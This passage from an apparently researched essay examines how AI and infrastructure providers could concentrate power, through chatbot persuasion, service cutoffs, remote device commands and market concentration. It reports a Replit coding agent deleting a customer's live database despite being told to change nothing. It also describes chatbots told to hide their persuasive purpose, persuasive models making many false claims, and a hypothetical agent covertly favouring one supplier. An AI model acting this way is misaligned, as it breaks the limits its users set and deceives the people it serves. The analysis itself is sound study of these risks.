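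The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

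Personalisation added less than half a point on average. This is consistent with the model in which personalisation maximises a firm's power, because the word has a different meaning there. In the model, a firm gives each person a reason to change by setting different terms for each of them. In the experiments, a chatbot adapted its arguments to what it knew about someone's views and background. A provider that tailors prices or rankings to each user could still gain a lot from doing so, even if tailored arguments work little better than standard ones.

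*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The Hackenburg result deserves more weight because its sample was much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models were often less accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling Llama 3.1 to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among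 people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested the same "facts and evidence" approach against skilled people. In its first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

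| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
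| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to. A coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

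Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers therefore think that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. This is plausible, but the speed limit reduced everything the AI wrote, including its explanations and examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of claims. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

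A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The donations were real money, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing one's vote.

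### Changes to Grok's political answers

All these chatbots argued as researchers had instructed. Providers can give similar instructions to assistants that people already use, and the clearest public examples involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

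In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval. In July 2025, xAI itself added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, then removed it within days, after Grok had praised Hitler.

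If xAI's accounts of the first two cases are right, one person inside the company was briefly able to change the political answers of a widely used assistant. Users noticed these changes quickly because they were crude. A slight preference for some sources over others would be far harder to spot, so the known cases may be a poor guide to how often such changes happen.

A chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is biased or see that it was instructed to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points when participants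 received no warning, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI, which nearly all of them already knew. When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

So a provider that wants to persuade people has a strong reason to keep its intentions secret. But people who had read the instructions were still swayed half as much as the others. The experiment required them to exchange at least two rounds of messages, and in ordinary life some of them might have closed the window instead.

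### From persuasion to mass control

Experiments like these study people who are already in a conversation about politics, whereas Velez and colleagues studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where this seemed natural, and at most once in a conversation.

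After eight weeks, the hidden campaign had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In another group, a single open conversation in which a chatbot argued against the person's view shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on the policy, the hidden campaign would have moved support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

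Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rarely the subject came up. Only 60% of the people in the hidden campaign ever saw a mention of basic income, and on average each person had two or three conversations that included one. But this can't be the whole explanation, and a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

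The experiment also showed how a provider could create more openings. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, and the share nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks. Both features were forms of selection and ranking, so the result suggests that a provider can influence what users talk about by controlling what they see when they open an app.

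Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, and that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. Their work is the best evidence against the idea that a provider could quietly reshape public opinion through chat alone. However, even a 1-point shift could decide a close race. In an election with 10 million voters, half of whom use the same assistant, it would change 50,000 votes. If those votes went from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 100,000.

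That calculation relies on an uncertain estimate of 1 point, and the true effect on votes could be zero or as high as 3.7 points. It also relies on a study of basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans hold firm views on it. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change.

Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. In September 2026, a follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* went back to 2,782 of the original participants, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared within five months.

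A provider could repeat its arguments, since people return to their assistants every day. It isn't known whether repetition would increase the effect, but weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign of this. A provider might not need a lasting effect to win an election, because it could concentrate its efforts on the final week, but keeping a population loyal for years would be much harder.

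Each of these experiments gave people one persuader at a time, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from several sides, as Vargiu and Nai point out. If both sides had equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out. A dominant provider could prevent this by letting its models argue for only some positions. Even then, it would have a monopoly only on assistants, and people would still hear from newspapers, candidates and their families.

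The ability to argue well is probably hard to monopolise. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers had trained the second model on 56,283 conversations in which they measured how far people's opinions moved. Such data is scarcer than the models. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most transcripts from its persuasion experiments, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive systems.

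Attention is even scarcer. A campaign group with an excellent open-weight model has to find strangers willing to discuss politics with the model for 15 minutes, while the provider of a popular assistant already has millions of daily users.

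## Influence over infrastructure and machines

A provider doesn't always need people's attention to influence them. If an organisation depends on its network, software or devices, the provider can change what the organisation does without persuading anyone. It can act in four ways:

- withdraw a service, for example by closing an account or switching off coverage in an area
- degrade a service, so that it still works but is too slow or unreliable for some uses
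- change how a device behaves by sending it new software
- command a machine directly, for example by telling a solar inverter to shut down, or do so through an AI agent that has access to the controls.

The best-documented case is the use in Ukraine of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink isn't an AI system, but cloud and AI providers can withdraw or degrade their services in much the same way.

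### Switching a service off

An online service usually checks each user against a list of accounts and permissions, so the provider can cut off a user by changing the list. SpaceX can also cut off Starlink users by area. Its internal map divides Starlink's coverage into hexagonal cells, and staff can cut off the terminals in some cells while the rest keep working.

*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (Daily Asian Age, 2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that Musk ordered a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake from Russia. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Reuters interviewed more than three dozen people, three of whom knew of the order.

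Ukrainian drones watching Russian forces stopped transmitting, and long-range artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said this was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the order at most delayed the advance.

A single decision therefore broke both the sensing and the intervention steps of the army's control loop. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. The same is true of a provider such as SpaceX, which could stop Ukraine from aiming its artillery but couldn't aim the artillery itself.

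Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. The three people believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any errors. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The three people are anonymous, but their account is more credible than a general denial because it fits what others experienced near the front.

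Accounts conflict about a better-known episode, also from September 2022. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, which thwarted a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that SpaceX had refused a request to activate it, according to Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* (2023). Isaacson accepted this, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports. But Euromaidan Press' *UP* cites witnesses who told the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda* that Musk did switch off the coverage during the attack. The accounts disagree on whether SpaceX withdrew a service or declined to extend one, but in both Musk made the decision.

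AI providers have cut off customers too. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. An Anthropic co-founder explained that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI.

### Slowing a service down

Degraded service is harder to diagnose because slow connections and dropped links also happen by accident. Restrictions in October and November 2026 affected Starshield, a secure version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), the US Department of Defense manages Starshield, and Ukraine's access to it became known in December 2024.

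*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) recounts that Russian forces began guiding drones through Starlink on a large scale in December 2025, and that one circled over Kyiv for hours on 26 January. Ukraine responded with speed restrictions and a whitelist. Since 2 February, a terminal in Ukraine has worked only if it is on this list, which Ukraine compiles and SpaceX enforces on its network. A Russian agent still managed to register more than 1,000 terminals.

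Ordinary terminals lost their connection above about 70 km/h, but special military accounts were exempt. Anyone who could cancel that exemption could therefore disable fast drones without affecting a terminal in a trench.

On 14 October, terminals with these special accounts began losing connection at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the drone and the unit. The threshold rose to 160 km/h the next day, which was still too low for some of the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones. SpaceX or the US government lifted the limits in late October, but Ukraine reported new ones on 12 November. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions* reports Ukraine's claim that all missions were failing after three days, and SpaceX's denial that it had changed anything.

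The effect on civilians is difficult to measure. In a letter to Musk, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) point out that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October, while the first restrictions were in place. That figure doesn't show how many more attacks Ukraine would have intercepted with a normal connection.

Nor is it clear who imposed the limits. Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, sets out most of the competing accounts:

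- Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield.
- Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) adds that one senior official said it did not come from the president, and that people who spoke to the news outlet Axios denied any involvement by the administration.
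- People familiar with the matter said the decision was Musk's, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the White House had ordered anything and said that decisions about access rested with SpaceX.
- President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."

A technical fault is also possible. The uneven thresholds of the first day would fit one, but the later limit of 160 km/h is almost exactly 100 miles per hour, which looks more like a setting that someone chose. If the White House gave the order, SpaceX was carrying out a government's decision. On 2 December, seven weeks after the first disruption, NATO still couldn't tell who had set the cap, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

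SpaceX's responsibility is clearer for the commercial Starlink service. On 24 October, Musk wrote that Ukraine's military had broken the terms of service by using Starlink for offensive drone strikes. He added, "That loophole was closed last week." Kelty (2026), in *Elon Musk admits closing Starlink ‘loophole’ in rant against ‘warmongers’*, treats this as an admission that SpaceX had changed what Ukraine could do. An adviser to President Zelensky disputed the change's practical effect, replying that earlier restrictions had already ruled out medium- and long-range strikes over commercial Starlink.

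### Updates and direct commands

Vehicles, drones and household equipment increasingly receive software updates over the internet. A well-designed device installs only updates that have the manufacturer's digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. This keeps outsiders from changing the software, but the device will accept anything the manufacturer signs, and few owners can check what an update does.

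In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, updated its apps to change where its drones could fly in the United States. DJI's software had blocked flights in certain restricted areas, such as those around some airports. After the update, pilots in most of these areas got a warning they could dismiss. American law had not required DJI to block these flights, so the company chose both to impose the restriction and to remove it. A similar update could have grounded drones in places where their owners were allowed to fly.

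A direct command uses the same kind of connection but takes effect at once. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, reported in 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach one of its electric buses over the mobile network to update its software and run diagnostics. Ruter found that this access extended to the battery and power supply, and concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but did not allege that it had ever done so.

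The evidence of actual use is stronger for solar inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels into the form that homes and the grid use. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, but it could not determine how many. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, so a company probably decided to disable them, but the report does not establish who sent the command.

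Losing one inverter mostly affects its owner. But if 100,000 homes are each sending 5 kilowatts to the grid, a command that stops all their inverters removes 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Grid operators keep reserves for such losses, though a large enough loss at the wrong moment could still cause blackouts.

Robots can have the same weakness. In 2025, security researchers found that the Chinese company Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with a remote-access service that could let anyone with the right key, whether or not they worked for Unitree, see through the robots' cameras and control them.

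### Agents with credentials

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions, can give its provider influence over equipment the provider neither made nor connected. The agent needs credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens, that let it send email, pay invoices or adjust a building's heating. The customer grants this access, but the provider runs the model and can change its standing instructions.

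Suppose a council lets an agent choose between three approved suppliers and pay bills of up to £5,000. The agent's provider could instruct it to prefer one supplier or to delay payments to another. This would resemble the changes to Grok's system prompt, but it would influence spending rather than opinions. The council could limit the damage by requiring a person to approve each payment or by checking the agent's records, though both would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

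There seems to be no public case of a provider deliberately turning its customers' agents against them. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit accidentally deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The accident isn't evidence of how likely deliberate misuse is, but it shows that some customers give agents enough access for a provider to cause the same damage without breaking in.

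### Chokepoints and substitution time

A provider's ability to do any of these things matters most when its customers can't quickly switch to something else. A *chokepoint* is a service or component whose holder can cut others off because they have no quick substitute. Whether a service is a chokepoint depends on the customer's *substitution time*, which is how long it takes to get an adequate replacement working, compared with how long the customer can manage without one:

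$$G=\max(0,\;S-B-N)$$

Here $S$ is the substitution time, $B$ is how long the customer's backup lasts, and $N$ is how much notice the provider gives. $G$ is how long the customer has to go without.

For example, a hospital keeps its patient records with a cloud provider. Its backup lasts 6 hours, and moving to another provider takes three weeks (504 hours). If the provider cuts it off without notice, the hospital goes without its records for 498 hours. An office buys the same service from the same provider but has a second supplier ready. It can switch in half an hour, and its staff have enough offline work for an hour, so $G$ is zero. The provider therefore has a chokepoint over the hospital but not over the office.

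If the hospital starts moving straight away, a week's warning cuts its gap to 330 hours and 30 days' warning closes it. Militarnyi reports that the October restrictions on Starshield came without warning.

The formula assumes that one customer moves at a time. If a large provider cut off a thousand hospitals together, its rivals might not have enough staff or computers to take them all, and the move could take months instead of three weeks. The formula also doesn't account for how much harm each hour without service does. A ten-minute gap could be disastrous for an air defence unit but barely noticeable to an accounts department.

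The time needed to replace a service can also depend on how it is used. Musk wrote in October that without Starlink the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately", because no other system was as hard to jam or blow up. He has an obvious interest in saying so. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that month that its situation was complex but under control, and that some systems did not need Starlink. They could both be right, since the battalion faced a speed limit and Musk described a complete shutdown. Windsurf was in a better position when it lost most of its supply of Claude, because it could immediately offer its users other companies' models and buy some access to Claude through third parties. Users who strongly preferred Claude were still worse off.

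### Whether contracts and lost custom deter abuse

A provider that cuts off a paying customer loses revenue, may have to pay damages, and may lose other customers who fear they are next. In a letter to the White House, members of Congress from Silicon Valley argue that the Starshield restrictions give customers around the world reason to consider American technology unreliable (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They note that the European Commission and India already aim to depend less on it, and warn that Congress may reconsider more than $700 million in broadband funding for SpaceX. These costs probably explain why most providers keep most services running, even for customers they dislike.

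But the threat of losing customers is weakest at a chokepoint, because they can't leave. On 5 November, less than two weeks after the first restrictions ended, a Ukrainian diplomat said Kyiv was urgently seeking talks on a new Starshield contract, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Even the US government, which has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, would find it hard to replace the company. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has threatened to restrict SpaceX's funding. Mollman reports that Congress had not restricted it by 21 November, and that doing so could disrupt services the American military relies on.

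Legal liability depends on a contract that forbids what the provider did. Ukraine's Starshield contract is with the US government, so Ukraine may have no direct claim against SpaceX. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, suggested that the terms of service let SpaceX impose restrictions on its own. According to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026), Rubio said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. This is hard to reconcile with reports of a contract that runs until 2027. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a provider when it is unclear whether a working contract exists.

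A customer also has to prove that the provider acted deliberately. When Starlink failed around Kherson in 2022, soldiers couldn't tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision, and the Pentagon could offer few explanations. The senators who wrote to Musk in November 2026 had to ask for network logs and records of configuration changes, because only SpaceX or the government would have them. A provider that slows a service slightly, or has an agent favour one supplier, is less likely to be caught than one that switches everything off.

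Compensation may also be too small to matter. Cloud contracts often limit it to a share of the customer's fees. If the hospital pays £20,000 a month, even a full refund for three weeks would be about £14,000, far less than the cost of cancelled operations.

Finally, commercial penalties deter only people who care enough about money. If the three people Reuters spoke to are right, Musk cut coverage around Kherson because he feared a nuclear war, and some senior American officials shared that fear. He may have been right to worry, but Ukraine's generals had no say in the decision, and a refund or lost contract would probably not have changed his mind if he thought he was preventing a nuclear attack.

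## When a capability is monopolised, and what drives concentration

A provider can dominate a market and still be easy to replace, while another with a small share may be the only one that a particular hospital or army can use. There are three ways to test whether a capability is monopolised:

- **Market share:** what proportion of sales or users each firm has.
- **Exclusive access:** whether anyone else can get the same data or operate the same controls.
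- **Substitution time:** how long the people affected would need to get an adequate replacement working.

Substitution time is the most direct indicator of whether a capability is monopolised, but it is the hardest to measure because few customers know how long switching takes until they have to do it. Market shares are much easier to find, but they can overstate or understate how monopolised a capability is.

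### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it is

$$40^2+30^2+20^2+10^2=1{,}600+900+400+100=3{,}000$$

A market with one firm would score 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms would score 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm here, with 40% of the market, contributes more than half of the total. An index of 3,000 is about the score of a market with 3.3 equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

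Suppose the four firms sell AI assistants and all rent their computers from the same cloud provider. The index is still 3,000, because it covers only the market for assistants. But the index for the cloud services the firms use is 10,000, and the provider could take all four assistants offline at once. A customer who pays for two of the assistants in case one fails would then lose both.

The index also depends on the market's boundaries. If the four firms ran street cameras in separate districts of a city, the citywide figure would be 3,000 again, but only one firm would watch any given street.

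### How concentrated the markets are

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic supplied 40% of the business market for language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. Those shares put the index at 2,770 or slightly more. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and benefits if the company looks successful, so Anthropic's lead deserves more suspicion than the combined total. The figures are also a year old. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the adoption of open-weight models as "brutally concentrated" too.

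Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% is slightly below the 63% in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Squaring and adding all the shares Haranas lists gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,350.

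That figure probably makes the market look more open than it is. Haranas lists Anthropic as a cloud supplier with 2% and OpenAI with around 1%, but Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, points out that both own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which are all on the same list. The real market is therefore a milder version of the four assistants on one cloud.

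Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although its data doesn't cover every owner. Google holds about 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. A long interruption in Nvidia's supply would therefore affect most of the large clouds at the same time.

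Smartphones are probably the most widespread sensors, and the market for their operating systems is more concentrated than any of these. Google's Android runs on roughly 70% of smartphones and Apple's iOS on nearly all the rest, which gives an index of about 5,800. But running on a large share of phones doesn't guarantee a company access to what they record. Many Android phones in China, for example, run without Google's services.

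### Several AI models, one satellite network

A clinic in a remote valley can choose among five AI assistants with equal market shares, but one satellite operator has a monopoly on its internet connection. Staff can switch to another assistant within minutes if their usual one fails, but if the operator cuts off the valley, they lose access to all five, and laying a cable might take a year.

As long as the traffic is encrypted, the operator can only disconnect the clinic. It can't read what the staff type or alter the answers. A clinic in a city with fibre and mobile networks could switch to one of those if it were disconnected, so the company can have a monopoly in the valley but not in the city, and its global market share doesn't show the difference. The valley clinic could protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own computer, which would keep working without a connection.

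An open-weight model is much less useful to someone without sensors. Suppose a local newspaper downloads one to find out whether the police are tracking its reporters' cars. Anyone can use the model, and the newspaper could replace it in an afternoon. But only the police and their supplier have the records from the number-plate readers, so nobody else can trace a car across town.

More competition among camera suppliers wouldn't change this either. It might lower the price the police pay, but drivers aren't the suppliers' customers and can't switch to another camera. For drivers, the most important factor is how exclusive the police's access to the records is, including whether a court or an independent auditor can check how the police use them.

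### Fixed costs, data, integration and internal models

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. A $1 billion training run works out at $1,000 each for a million users but $10 each for 100 million, so the larger firm can charge less or spend more on its next model. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this spending grows with sales, because Anthropic needs more computers to serve more customers. But a newcomer has to pay for training before it has any customers.

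Large technology companies can afford this more easily than most. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, expected them to spend another $745 billion in 2026. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the most recorded training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models have no recorded figure for training computation, including many of the newest leading ones, so other companies may belong on that list.

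User data can reinforce a lead, because a service with many users collects more data, which it can use to improve and attract more users. This matters most when data goes out of date quickly. A rival to Google's traffic service in Boston, for example, would need a constant supply of new driving data. The effect seems weaker for language models. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, even though ChatGPT had by far the most users of any AI assistant.

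Integration means one company owns several of the layers a service needs. Google designs chips, runs a large cloud, trains the Gemini models and supplies Android, so a rival to its assistant may have to buy from Google or build several businesses at once. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, so it now controls both Starlink and Grok. It could cut off a region's internet access and change how a popular assistant answers political questions. But integration can also increase competition. Google's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, and Google could develop them partly because it had its own uses for them.

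Companies may also keep their best models for themselves. An internal model has no market share, so it doesn't affect the index, even though its developer has exclusive access to it. The developer can use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. If a company uses each model for two months before releasing it, a rival that matches the public version on its release date is still two months behind. Whether this lead grows depends on how much the internal model speeds up research, which outsiders can rarely check.

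### Why AI might move decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how AI could concentrate control throughout the economy. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows things a distant executive doesn't, such as which regular customer likes peppermint ice cream. Even if all this knowledge reached the executive, no human could process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by making that data easier to process.

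Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the managers of two branches. They agree on who owns the cafés, then each decides how much effort to invest, and afterwards they divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café keeps it if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

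The balance depends on two numbers. $\lambda$ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. $\alpha$ is the fraction of that effort's value with one café that she could still get without headquarters. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they add over every order in which the group could form. The part of a manager's reward that depends on ownership is then proportional to $\lambda/6$ if headquarters owns the cafés, and to $1/6+\alpha/2$ if she owns hers. Her incentive is stronger under central ownership when

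$$\frac{\lambda}{6}>\frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda>1+3\alpha$$

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If a manager could get 20% of the value on her own, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, a café is useless to it without the manager who understands the place. Central ownership then weakens the managers' incentives with no gain from coordination, so local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. The condition above applies once AI turns what the managers know into data that headquarters can own.

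Headquarters must also be able to process the data. If there are $N$ similar managers and it can handle only $K$ of their cafés, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

In a chain of 11 cafés where $\alpha$ is 0.5, coordination must make effort more than 8.8 times as valuable if headquarters can handle two cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 11, the threshold falls to 1.6.

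Surveillance fits this model well. Number-plate readers reveal far more together than separately, so $\lambda$ is high and $\alpha$ is low. Persuasion fits less well, because a campaigner with a good open-weight model can argue effectively without belonging to a network.

The evidence for the model comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of that rise came before modern AI, and retail changed in many other ways over those decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue, and that rare situations, slow communications and legal requirements can keep decisions local. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking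 share of the economy.

Their model also compares only how much value each arrangement produces for the parties to it. A police force and its camera supplier could both gain from a central database while the people they track lose.

### Goldfarb's reply

Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI might instead move knowledge outwards. A café chain's headquarters has a lot of hard-to-copy knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while much of a branch's work is already in the franchise manual. With AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

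Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters could share its knowledge with the branches, but they still think central control will do better where the branches' decisions depend heavily on one another. Neither side has measured how common such cases are, so the disagreement is hard to settle from theory alone.

Goldfarb's other examples include Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where many small sellers use shared tools but make their own business decisions. These are good examples of decentralised business, but not of decentralised sensing or influence. Amazon can observe sales across its whole marketplace and decides how to rank the products. AI could therefore create thousands of independent firms that all depend on the same few platforms.

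Finally, he says AI may spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. But he says developers' power will be limited only if several models continue to compete, and that open models would increase the pressure on developers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the best evidence against a lasting monopoly on AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

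These figures depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over 2026, using a different index.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests.

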